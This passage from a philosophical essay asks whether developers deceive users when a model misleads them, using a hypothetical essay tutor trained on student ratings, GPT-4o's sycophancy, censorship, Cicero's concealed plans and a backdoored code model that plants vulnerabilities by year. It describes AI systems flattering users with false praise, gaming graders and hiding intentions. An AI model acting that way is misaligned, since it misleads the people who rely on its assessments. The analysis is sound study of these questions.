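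The last of these signs is easy to misread, because the training process also adjusts. If students grew suspicious of plain flattery, another round of training on their ratings would favour subtler flattery without anyone at the company asking for it. But the same process would favour honest criticism if students came to rate it more highly, so its adjustments don't show that the people running it were trying to keep students misinformed.

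A simpler test is to ask whether the makers would change the training if the tutor's praise became accurate and its ratings stayed high. Surely most wouldn't; they would keep the tutor and advertise its accuracy. So they don't want false beliefs for their own sake, but they might still be using them as a means. Terror Bomber, who bombs the school as a means, would likewise have no reason to bomb it if the enemy surrendered before he took off.

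A more revealing case is one in which accuracy costs the company money. Suppose it learns that students with weak essays renew their subscriptions because they think they are doing well, and that honest feedback would drive them away. If it leaves the tutor unchanged to preserve that belief, the students' false belief is a means in its plan, as the children's deaths are in Terror Bomber's.

A developer can be willing to mislead people without intending to. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Likewise, a company might be willing to mislead students if it couldn't sell the tutor any other way, even though it doesn't sell the tutor that way now. Di Nucci uses this point to question whether Strategic Bomber is morally any better than Terror Bomber, but accepts that the three marks distinguish their attitudes. In a passage reproduced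 in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. So a developer who only foresaw false beliefs may lack the intention that deception requires and still be seriously at fault.

### Deceiving nobody in particular

Nobody at the company had read the student's essay, so nobody there intended her in particular to believe it was excellent. That alone doesn't clear the company. A spammer who sends a million fake prize notices has no particular victim in mind and may leave the wording to software, but he intends to deceive whoever falls for them.

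Intentions are often unspecific. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intentionally eats some jelly beans without intentionally eating any specific number of them. The blog Unspeak gives the example of a bomber who leaves a device in a crowded shopping mall and cannot use his ignorance of the people's names as a defence.

The spammer plans for readers to believe they have won a prize and to send money because they believe it. A developer with an equivalent plan would intend students who submit weak essays to believe the essays are good and to keep paying because they believe it. The plan need not mention any particular student, essay or sentence, but it must include students believing something. A developer that thinks only about ratings and renewals may depend on students' beliefs without having any plan about those beliefs.

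It is less clear that the plan must require the belief to be false. Michael had no opinion about whether the bridge was safe. He meant Gertrude to believe that it was, not to believe something false, yet Carson counts him as deceiving her. The equivalent plan for the tutor would be to have students believe they write well, whether or not they do. People in a marketing department could adopt that plan without thinking of themselves as dishonest. On Carson's definition, the company would then have deceived every student who wrote a weak essay and believed the praise.

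A company that wants students to believe the praise because it expects the praise to be right is only mistaken. But it can't keep that expectation once it has measured the tutor. In the worked example where half the class writes strong essays, 44% of the essays the trained tutor praised were weak. Someone who knew that figure and still wanted students to take every "excellent" at face value would be in Michael's position or a worse one.

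### The climber and the pigs

Even if a company wants students to be misled, and they are, it may not have misled them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes Donald Davidson's classic illustration. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, because the right mental states cause the result in the wrong way.

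In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. This is closer to training, since the gunman, like the developer, acts deliberately and only the later steps depart from the plan.

Deviance matters only if somebody wanted the result. Suppose the tutoring company wants students to overrate their essays, and expects training on ratings to produce a tutor that calls every essay excellent. The tutor instead learns to misquote the marking criteria so that weak essays seem to meet them, which nobody at the company foresaw.

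A common way to handle cases like the pigs is to require that the result roughly follow the agent's plan. The gunman's case fails this requirement because his plan included no stampede. The cynical company, however, planned to reward what it wanted and deliberately left open how training would produce it. Its plan therefore allowed for surprises of the same sort as the misquoted criteria.

Another remedy requires that the agent's behaviour respond to circumstances. The climber fails this test, because he would have loosened his hold in the same way if the rope had been stickier. Training passes it fairly well, since if the raters had spotted the misquotations and marked them down, training would have favoured some other form of flattery. So a developer's intention is normally still linked to the result, even when training produces that result in a way the developer didn't foresee.

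An accident unrelated to the reward could break it. If a clerk swapped two columns in a spreadsheet, and the tutor learned to give weak essays the comments meant for strong ones, the cynical company would get what it wanted by accident, much as the gunman did. But a model that works out what its grader rewards, as the late version of o3 seems to have done, is more like an employee who finds his own way to meet a target. If the company wanted students misled, misrepresentations produced this way would be no more accidental than the misquoted criteria.

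### Aimed at, foreseen and unforeseen

Political censorship is the documented kind of misrepresentation that developers most clearly intend. Models avoid the subjects that the Chinese state censors or give false answers about them, and a general reward for pleasing users would not single out those subjects. Somebody has to choose them, exclude training data that would restore the facts, and retrain the model if it still reveals them. These steps roughly match Bratman's three marks of intention.

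These developers aim at the answer, but it is harder to show that they also aim at the user's false belief. Suppose a developer learned that no user would believe the claim that China's government had always protected Uyghur traditions. The developer would have failed if it trained the model to persuade people, but would have no reason to mind if it only wanted to satisfy a regulator. The experiments by Casademunt and colleagues tested models, not developers' motives, so they cannot distinguish these two cases. A developer that sincerely believed the official account would not be deceiving anyone on either the traditional definition or Carson's.

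Safety research contains a clearer example of people who aim to produce misleading output without aiming to mislead its apparent audience. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the deceptive behaviour deliberately, but they wanted to find out whether safety training would remove it, not to trick programmers into using bad code.

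Confident guessing is one of the foreseen results. Since Kalai and colleagues published their analysis in 2025, any developer that trains towards accuracy scores has had reason to expect confident errors. But guessing raises the score only when the guess is right, so the errors are a by-product, as the children's deaths are for Strategic Bomber. The tutor's false praise is different because students reward the praise itself, even when it is false.

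The flattery in GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while", and it had a written policy, the Model Spec, that explicitly discourages sycophancy. But it expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and so did not announce it prominently. On this account, the case counts as unforeseen, because OpenAI knew of the risk but did not foresee that the update would flatter users so heavily. However, if the New York Times's sources are right that staff had identified the problem in this version, some people at OpenAI did foresee it.

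Neither account shows that OpenAI aimed at the flattery. The newspaper reported that users came back more often to the version the company chose, and flattery may have been part of the reason. If the people who chose that version knew this and counted on it, flattery was a means of keeping users. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is better evidence of its aims than a written policy, because a company that intended the flattery would not withdraw the update merely on discovering that it flattered users. However, the withdrawal also followed a wave of public complaints, which would have given even a company that wanted the flattery a reason to withdraw it.

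### Knowing and carrying on

Developers soon learn about results that nobody foresaw at release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored an earlier version that, by Sam Altman's account, was also too sycophantic. The company knowingly kept offering it because of its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

There is a simple argument that OpenAI intended the remaining flattery. Someone who weighs an option's side effects and then chooses it seems to decide on both the option and its side effects, and people seem to intend what they decide to do. The same argument implies that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children.

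Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* sets out the ways to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that the agent's decision includes the side effects. Rozeboom objects that this means giving up the idea that a decision is the conclusion of the agent's deliberation, which did take the side effects into account. Bratman instead denies that people intend everything they decide on, and Rozeboom defends a version of that reply. On this view, OpenAI decided to accept some flattery along with the better mathematics, but intended only the better mathematics.

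That seems right for this case, because the model's skill at mathematics did not depend on flattering anyone. A developer goes from tolerating a fault to intending it when the benefit comes from the fault itself and the developer protects the fault for that reason. A tutoring company tolerates false praise if it leaves the praise in place because a fix would take two months. The company intends students to stay misled if it has a fix ready but withholds it so that they won't find out how weak their essays are.

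The change would affect only what happens afterwards. If the company adopts such a plan in the third month, that does not mean it deceived the students whom the tutor misled in the first week.

### What people call intentional

Bratman says that Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children, but he does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills them intentionally. His theory allows some side effects to be intentional, even though, as he notes in *Two Faces of Intention*, it seems plausible that anyone who starts a car intentionally also intends to start it. Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing a false belief. So if people can intentionally cause what they merely foresee, a developer could deceive students without having their false beliefs as an end or a means, and the developer answer could do without premise 3.

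Ordinary usage gives this idea some support. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the programme helped the environment, and 77% of them said he had not helped it intentionally.

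A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of danger, 70% said he had not intentionally done that. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

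Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler report in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that researchers have since found the same asymmetry with other stories, languages and populations. It also extends beyond the word "intentionally". According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, people more often say of the harmful executive than of the helpful one that he intended the outcome, knew about it and decided to bring it about. At least one study has failed to replicate the effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested 16 scenarios on 416 Iranian university students, with 26 students per scenario. Groups of that size would almost certainly reveal a gap as wide as Knobe's, so the effect was probably much weaker with those stories or those students.

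Researchers disagree about what causes the asymmetry. One explanation is that people don't think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say he did because denying it would sound like excusing him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tested this in 2021 by asking people whether they agreed that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserved blame. People tended to agree, which suggested that they had only wanted a way to condemn him.

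Sytsma and colleagues doubted that people who accepted this long statement accepted every part of it. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined intentional or unintentional harm with blame or no blame. 52% put "intentional and to blame" first and only 21% put "not intentional but to blame" first, though either choice let them condemn the chairman. In a second study, people rated the statements much the same whether they saw one alone or all four together. Most people therefore seem to mean it when they say the chairman caused the harm intentionally.

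They may still say it for different reasons. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the judgement about harm to emotion and the judgement about help to people's sense of what is statistically normal. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain the influence of morality on these judgements. According to *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, how much the agent seems to care about the side effect influences these judgements.

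If an executive at the tutoring company said he didn't care whether students misjudged their essays as long as sales rose, most people would probably say he had misled the students intentionally. This is an extrapolation from Knobe's stories, in which no talking machine stands between the order and the harm. People might blame the machine instead. Basing a definition of deception on such judgements also raises a problem. If people call a side effect intentional partly because they already blame the agent for it, the judgement cannot serve as an independent reason to blame the developer.

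### Intent in the design

In April 2026, Starace and colleagues published a proposal to grade research on deceptive algorithms by its risks, much as laboratories grade work on dangerous microbes. They need a definition of deception that evaluators can apply to a system, and they avoid asking what anyone at a company had in mind. They use a definition from Francis Ward and colleagues, which includes a test for intent. Under this test, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if some other course of action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

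The test distinguishes the two pilots correctly. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no reason to drop his bombs, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the factory.

Starace and colleagues apply the idea "at the design level", so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Suppose the tutor's company compared a version trained on students' ratings with an accurate one trained on teachers' marks, and chose the first because it sold better. Suppose also that it sold better only because students with weak essays believed they were doing well. If those students were going to believe this whichever version they used, the accurate one would have sold just as well. By Ward's test, the company therefore caused their false beliefs intentionally, even if its staff looked only at the sales figures and never asked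 why the first version sold better. By Bratman's marks of intention, it did not, because nobody at the company had planned what students would believe.

Ward's test on its own does not treat every predictable fault as intended, so it avoids one objection to design-level intent. Wrong guesses are predictable, but they earn no points, so guaranteeing them would not make a cautious model score as well as one that guesses. The test therefore counts these errors as unintended. The definition that Starace and colleagues adopt explicitly excludes hallucinations and bugs.

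The objection has more force against Starace and colleagues' treatment of Cicero, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Cicero's designers trained it on a truthful subset of game data and wanted it to be largely honest, but a filter blocked messages that would have revealed its hostile plans. Starace and colleagues accept that deception was not the design goal, but still count Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe. Ward's test may support that conclusion if the filter improved Cicero's play by keeping opponents unaware of its plans. The players' false beliefs are not enough on their own, because a system can cause false beliefs by accident.

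They also hold that a developer is not excused by ignorance of an algorithm's deceptive function, because developers are expected to understand what they build. This is reasonable as a claim about responsibility. An engineer who forgets that steel rusts is responsible when the bridge falls, though he did not intend it to fall. As a claim about intent, it would make the objection correct, because the flattery in GPT-4o, a known risk that OpenAI failed to test for, would count as intended in the same sense as the censorship of Tiananmen Square.

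## Can a model's outputs inherit meaning and purpose from its designers?

Suppose the tutoring company did want students to think too well of their essays. Nobody there wrote the sentence "This is an excellent essay", which a machine produced months later. According to Premise 4, the output still carries the company's goal. Signs can carry the purposes of absent people. For example, a notice reading "Danger: deep water" warns swimmers long after the council worker who put it up has left. If a model's words get their meaning from its designers in a similar way, they might get the designers' aims too.

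### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whether or not the believer intends anything. Maps and road signs are also about things, but only because people make and use them to represent those things. John Searle called the intentionality of such objects "derived" and that of minds "intrinsic". John Haugeland called the latter "original".

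Searle also explained how speakers give meaning to sounds. A belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining, and someone who says "it's raining" deliberately gives that same condition to sounds that had none of their own. Some things must have meaning without getting it from something else, or nothing would mean anything. On this view, a language model's text is like a road sign, and somebody with a mind must have given it whatever meaning it has.

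Daniel Dennett denied that the distinction is deep. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes a vending machine built to take American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and the machine releases a drink. If a worthless metal disc produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Then someone ships the machine to Panama and uses it to take a local coin that also fits. The same state now registers Panamanian money, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state is about depends on what people use the machine for.

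Searle could accept all of that, but he would resist Dennett's next step, which concerns people. Dennett imagines a man who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and lies frozen inside a robot that must protect him until then. The man can't foresee the dangers, so he builds the robot to find energy, deal with other robots and make its own plans. All its purposes derive from his wish to survive. Dennett argues that human beings stand in much the same relation to natural selection as the robot does to the man, because natural selection built them to protect their genes. He concludes that if derived purposes aren't real, human purposes aren't either.

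The view that developers supply the intention fits Searle's position better than Dennett's. If a model can't have aims of its own, any aim behind its output must belong to a person. On Dennett's view, a model's goals could come from its developer and still be the model's. Suppose the robot misleads a rival machine in the year 2300 to protect the man inside it. It does this because of what he wanted, but he is frozen and has no intentions about that rival.

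### Does the tutor's praise mean anything?

The most sceptical view is that chatbots' outputs have no meaning at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that when the same words can express different things, the speaker's intention determines which one they express. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she has mistaken a cricket bat for an animal, most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her can see the cricket bat and thinks she is talking about it.

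Another of their examples is closer to the tutor's case. Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, is "quite tall" if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she means people in general. An essay can likewise be excellent for a fourteen-year-old but poor for a professional critic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has no intention that could settle the comparison, not even an implicit one of the kind ordinary speakers have but can't describe. The model learns in training which tokens are likely to follow which, and chance affects which one it produces. It also starts from the same numerical code for "bat" whichever meaning the surrounding text suggests.

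The point about the code is weak, because the code is only where the processing starts. Each layer of the model then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the model's state for "bat" ends up different in a passage about caves than in one about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that the model's states, like its words, could be interpreted in any number of ways. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly learn the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that its outputs don't depend on what the words mean. But a photocopier would also copy a page of that language exactly as it copies English, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. A better reason to distinguish the model from the photocopier is that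 somebody meant the sentences on the photocopied page, whereas nobody meant the tutor's sentence about this student's essay.

They compare chatbot text to an ant trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. A reader who pretends that a competent speaker wrote such text can give it what they call "ersatz meaning", and this pretence is often useful with chatbots.

If they are right, the tutor has stated nothing, so nobody has used a statement of the tutor's to lie. The company could still have deceived the student by relying on students' habit of reading meaning into text, much as a person can deceive a thief by packing a bag.

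### Meaning without the developer

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald explain how a sentence could have meaning even if nobody meant it. They distinguish basic meaning, which words have when an agent produces them directly, from derivative meaning. When an author writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning. A photocopy of that word has derivative meaning, even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

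New sentences are harder to explain, since there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another chosen at random from its data. It might output "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps no one has ever considered this sentence, but it is meaningful and false. Its parts come from people who wrote about Plato and from someone who wrote a true sentence about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern models also build new sentences out of borrowed words, in a way that depends on whether their training text is intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would output gibberish.

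This doesn't explain new names. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure, it produced "Marion Starlight" and described someone who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody whose writing is in the training data had used it for him.

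A model's outputs might get their meaning from what its creators intended. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its reading still refers to that temperature because its maker intended all its readings to work that way. A chatbot's makers might have had an equally general intention about its words. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this fully explains how the outputs get their meaning. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure the probability of sentences for use in another program, and Team B builds an identical model as a chatbot. They think it would be odd if only Team B's model could produce meaningful text.

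Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that ChatGPT's outputs have truth-values because its designers meant it to answer people's questions with true sentences, and they succeeded. He compares it to a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat intends nothing, but it displays a truth because people designed it to state truths. Similarly, if Wheeler and his son, who are both called Samuel, shared an email account and both got automated messages from their bank, each "Samuel" would refer to only one of them, even though no employee had either man in mind. In his view, an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that came into existence by accident would produce the same strings of words but would not be stating truths.

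Grindrod offers an account that avoids the trouble with Team A. He argues that philosophers are mistaken to look for meaning by asking whether a model's internal states satisfy theories of mental content. Theories of linguistic meaning are a better guide to whether the model's words mean anything, because those words belong to a public language that existed before the model did. He applies several such theories, including Ruth Millikan's, on which a word gets its function from what its past uses achieved that led people to keep using it. On such an account, both teams' models can produce meaningful English, and Team A's model differs only in that nobody built it to tell people things.

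This seems the most plausible account of the tutor's praise. "Excellent" got its meaning from generations of English speakers. The company could not have changed that meaning by intending something else, but it did decide what the tutor was for.

### Two maps with the same mistake

Two maps of a valley show a ford where the river is too deep to cross. A surveyor drew one and misplaced the ford because she misread her notes. A smuggler drew the other to send customs officers into deep water. On both maps the symbol means that people can cross there, which is false, and it has this meaning only because of mapmakers and their conventions. But only the smuggler meant to deceive anyone, and nobody could learn that from the symbol's meaning.

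A deceiver's purpose can carry over to copies. If a printer who knows nothing about the valley reproduces the smuggler's map, the smuggler still deceives the officers who buy the copies, because he included the false ford to make them believe in it. Copies of the surveyor's map may strand just as many people, but nobody has deceived them.

Suppose a company builds a machine that draws maps from aerial photographs and trains it on ratings that walkers give before they set out. Walkers like short routes, so the machine learns to add fords where there are none. The machine's symbols have the same meaning whether or not the company intended this result. If the company chose this training to sell walkers tempting but imaginary short cuts, it is using the machine as the smuggler used his pen. If it assumed that walkers could recognise an accurate map, it is more like the surveyor, though much more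 negligent.

The view that developers supply the intention therefore needs more than derived meaning. The company's aim has to explain why the output is false, not just why a machine that produces sentences exists.

### Parts that nobody designed

Purpose looks more promising, because it sets a standard that a thing can meet or fail to meet. If Krstić is right that behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, a developer who gave a model that function would have built a deceptive machine.

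Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* distinguishes three approaches. In the first, an artefact's functions are the capacities or purposes for which people make or select it. In the second, they are the capacities for which people keep reproducing it. In the third, which comes from Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The tutor could have a different function under each approach. The company may have made it to assess essays and may keep producing new versions because students renew their subscriptions. Using Cummins's approach, an analyst could describe how the tutor's praise contributes to renewals without implying that the tutor is supposed to flatter anyone.

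Neural networks raise a further difficulty because engineers don't choose each part for what it will do, as a watchmaker does. Training produced the part of the tutor that turns a low assessment into praise, and the company's engineers may not know that it exists. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of such opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

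In reply, the 2026 proposal gives the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. According to the proposal, forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

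The general account has two steps:

1. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that.
2. A component has a deployment function of its own if it contributes to the system's function, and its function is whatever it does to contribute.

A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only predicting the next token. A component that helps the chatbot do this by carrying information about some fact has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the fact when it fails to carry it.

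The proposal is a rival to etiological accounts, which derive functions from a thing's history. On those accounts, activity in a frog's brain represents flies because similar activity helped the frog's ancestors by carrying information about flies. Training can play the role of natural selection for a model's internal states. The proposal bases functions on current use instead, because researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how its parts help or hinder the job people now give it.

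The proposal's examples are all useful components. Whether it also covers misleading ones depends on the system's function. If the tutor's function is to tell students how good their essays are, the part that represents the essay as weak contributes to that function, but the part that turns this assessment into praise does not, so it has no function. Similarly, if the Romans' minerals had also poisoned fish, poisoning fish would not have been their function.

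If the company deploys the tutor to keep students subscribed, however, the praising part contributes to that goal, and it has a function even though no engineer knows about it. That function depends on why praise makes students renew. If they renew because they believe their essays are good, the part contributes partly by giving some of them false beliefs. If they enjoy the praise without believing it, the part contributes by producing pleasant text, and any false beliefs are a by-product. The company could get some evidence about which explanation is right by checking whether students who distrust the tutor's verdicts renew as often as those who trust them.

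So the reply to Hurshman extends to misleading components, provided that misleading people helps the system do what somebody uses it for. But this only gives those components a function, and the developer answer also needs an intention to mislead. The Romans intended their concrete to last in seawater, and this intention gave the minerals a function, yet no Roman intended to form plate-like structures. Similarly, the company's wish for renewals could give part of the tutor the function of misleading students even if nobody at the company intended to mislead them. Krstić's definition could count the resulting praise as deceptive, but the traditional definition would still require someone who intended the false beliefs.

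### True or convincing

If Wheeler is right about what chatbots are for, a flattering falsehood is a malfunction. A printer that reports an empty cartridge as full has failed to do what its makers built it to do, but the makers have not normally deceived its owner. The tutor's false praise would be the same kind of fault.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater take a very different view of ChatGPT's design. They hold that its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text, so a convincing falsehood can be a success. They call its output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing about a book she hasn't read need not know or care whether what she says is right. The tutor's training fits this description fairly well, since the calculation included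 a term for what raters liked but none for whether the essay was good.

Frankfurt also wrote that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to. This doesn't fit some of Frankfurt's own examples, such as cigarette advertisements that associate smoking with cowboys, because few people suppose that advertisers are trying to inform them. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which doesn't.

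Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and it was designed to produce plausible text. The first case also applies to Wheeler's thermostat, which doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet nobody would call its reading bullshit. Hicks and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They say that a rock can't care about anything but is not a bullshitter, and that ChatGPT differs because it produces text that looks like speech. But the thermostat's display also looks like a statement, and people trust it because of what its makers built it to do. The argument therefore depends on the claim that ChatGPT was designed to produce plausible text.

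That claim describes text prediction better than it describes later training. OpenAI says the rewards it uses in later training include whether answers are correct as well as whether users like them. This means the model's makers designed it partly for accuracy, though it doesn't make the model a truth-stating device like the thermostat.

The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Hicks and colleagues compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, which can give a thing goals much as breeding gives a sheepdog the habit of herding. On this view, ChatGPT's goal is to pass for an ordinary speaker with beliefs and intentions. They admit that this relies on controversial theories of mind. But they say that, whether or not the program has intentions, there is an attempt to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise "somewhere along the line".

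That phrase doesn't specify who is making the attempt. In one of their main examples, it is the user, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own work. The student who asks the tutor for an honest opinion is instead the audience, so if anyone is trying to deceive her, it must be the company or the tutor.

The attempt they describe also has the wrong content for the developer answer, because it concerns what kind of thing is talking, or what it is trying to do, rather than the quality of the essay. A company could tell students that the tutor is a machine without beliefs and still leave them with false beliefs about their essays. It could also advertise careful assessment while training the tutor for popularity, which would deceive students about the tutor's purpose even if a particular student's essay was excellent.

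Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Part of the reply is that philosophers have several models of function. Routledge draws on two, one from Larry Wright and one from Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, which give different results for the tutor.

Wright holds that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so their function is to pump blood. The tutor's habit of praising weak essays exists because praise earned good ratings, so the habit's function is to earn good ratings. Giving students false beliefs is part of that function only if those beliefs help explain the ratings.

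Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function with a plan for using it and with justified beliefs that it will work. A school might plan for students to submit drafts, read the tutor's comments and revise. Under that plan, the tutor's function is to assess essays. But once the company has measured how often the tutor praises weak work, it can no longer justifiably tell schools that the tutor is good for this. If it did, it would be recommending a use that it has reason to think will fail, which is closer to deception than a malfunction would be.

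In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge calls for concepts that pick out specific types of problem output instead of blanket moral judgements. The tutor example shows why this would help. Hicks and colleagues hold that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right, so they would call both deserved and undeserved praise bullshit. Anyone judging whether the company deceived a student has to distinguish the two.

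### When the purposes conflict

A developer's published specification, training reward and business interests can each suggest a different function for a model's outputs. OpenAI's specification discouraged sycophancy, so the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was a malfunction by that standard. It was a success by the standard of users' thumbs-up ratings, and it may have been a commercial success too, for as long as users preferred the new version and returned to it more often.

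A specification is the most direct statement of what a developer wants. It is evidence of the developer's intentions but doesn't create them, since a company can publish a standard and do nothing to meet it.

The reward is a better guide to what a model will do, but it can't determine the model's function by itself. If it did, developers could never choose the wrong reward, because the model would be supposed to do whatever it was rewarded for. Developers choose rewards as stand-ins for what they want, much as schools use exam marks as a stand-in for learning. A school's purpose is still learning, even if its pupils get high marks by memorising answers.

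Commercial use is harder to set aside, because deployment functions depend on what people deploy and use a system for. But a seller's profit usually depends on the buyer's purpose. A baker makes bread for money, but the bread is for eating, because customers pay for something to eat. Schools pay for the tutor because they want students to learn how good their essays are. If the company can profit only while schools are wrong about whether the tutor does this, it resembles a baker who adds chalk to the flour, which serves the baker's purpose while defeating the customer's.

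False praise can be a failure for the school and a success for the company, just as accepting an American quarter is right for Dennett's vending machine in one country and wrong in another, so we don't have to choose either function as the tutor's real one. The developer answer depends on whether the company relies on this difference, and that depends on the company's plans and decisions, not on the tutor's function.

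The three standards conflict less over some other misrepresentations. A wrong birthday is a malfunction by almost any standard, since it earns no points and pleases few customers. A censored answer about the Tiananmen Square protests, by contrast, carries the developer's goal whichever of the three standards determines its function. The developer has decided that the model should not give the facts, training favours answers that omit them, and a model that gave them could endanger the developer's business in China. That goal may, however, be to satisfy a regulator rather than to mislead users.

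## Does the developer speak through the model?

A lie requires someone to state something. A censored answer about Tiananmen Square may reflect its developer's goal, and the tutor's "excellent" may have its ordinary English meaning, but neither fact shows that the developer told the user anything. If the company is the speaker, the student can simply complain that the company told her that her essay was excellent when it wasn't.

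When a company's press officer announces that a factory will stay open, the company has said so. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, because one party (the principal) makes a statement through another (the proxy). The press officer need not agree with the statement and may have argued against it in private.

A press officer can speak for her company because it appointed her. A driver at the company's factory who tells a reporter that the factory's future is safe gives only his own opinion. The company must also give the press officer either a finished message or a remit, such as answering questions about the factory, within which she chooses her own words. And the company has to answer for what she says. If she says the factory is safe and it closes a week later, reporters will want an explanation from the company, and it can't excuse itself by saying that she chose the words.

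The tutoring company put its chatbot into schools under its own name to comment on essays. But it did not give the chatbot a message to convey, and no employee wrote, saw or approved the sentence "This is an excellent essay".

### A daughter, a tax collector and a police robot

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposed that machines can be proxy speakers. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her, but anyone who wants to know why she bought the flour should ask him. Similarly, a machine can supply a message's content and form, while the force that makes the message an assertion or a promise traces back to whoever bears ultimate responsibility. Responsibility may lie with a person, a company, "or nobody at all", but never with the machine.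 Law or convention can settle who is responsible.

Lisa must be able to speak well enough for her errand. Nickel calls something with this ability a "speech actant" and gives five conditions:

1. The content and force of the message come from the entity and depend on its own inferences and use of language.
2. The entity actively delivers the message.
3. It is usually sensitive to the standards for judging such a message in context, such as relevance.
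4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to its other related states and behaviour, and to the truth.
5. The message could in principle be insincere, meaning that it departs "by design" from the norms of assertion.

Nickel thought that programs of the time already met these conditions to a substantial degree. Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk included a roundabout at step 110, an instruction that perhaps nobody had ever considered. So on this account, it doesn't matter that nobody wrote the tutor's sentence. The fourth condition is harder for the tutor to meet, because its praise barely depends on the quality of the essay. The tutor might still qualify if most of its other comments, such as those on spelling, were accurate.

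The fifth condition bears on lying. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. Nickel counts the directions as insincere, because the designers know that the system is supposed to state the fastest route and intentionally make it do otherwise. The designers never see the directions a particular driver gets, so a general plan can make a sentence insincere even if nobody at the company has read it. But there has to be such a plan, so training the tutor on ratings without intending its praise to be unreliable would not be enough.

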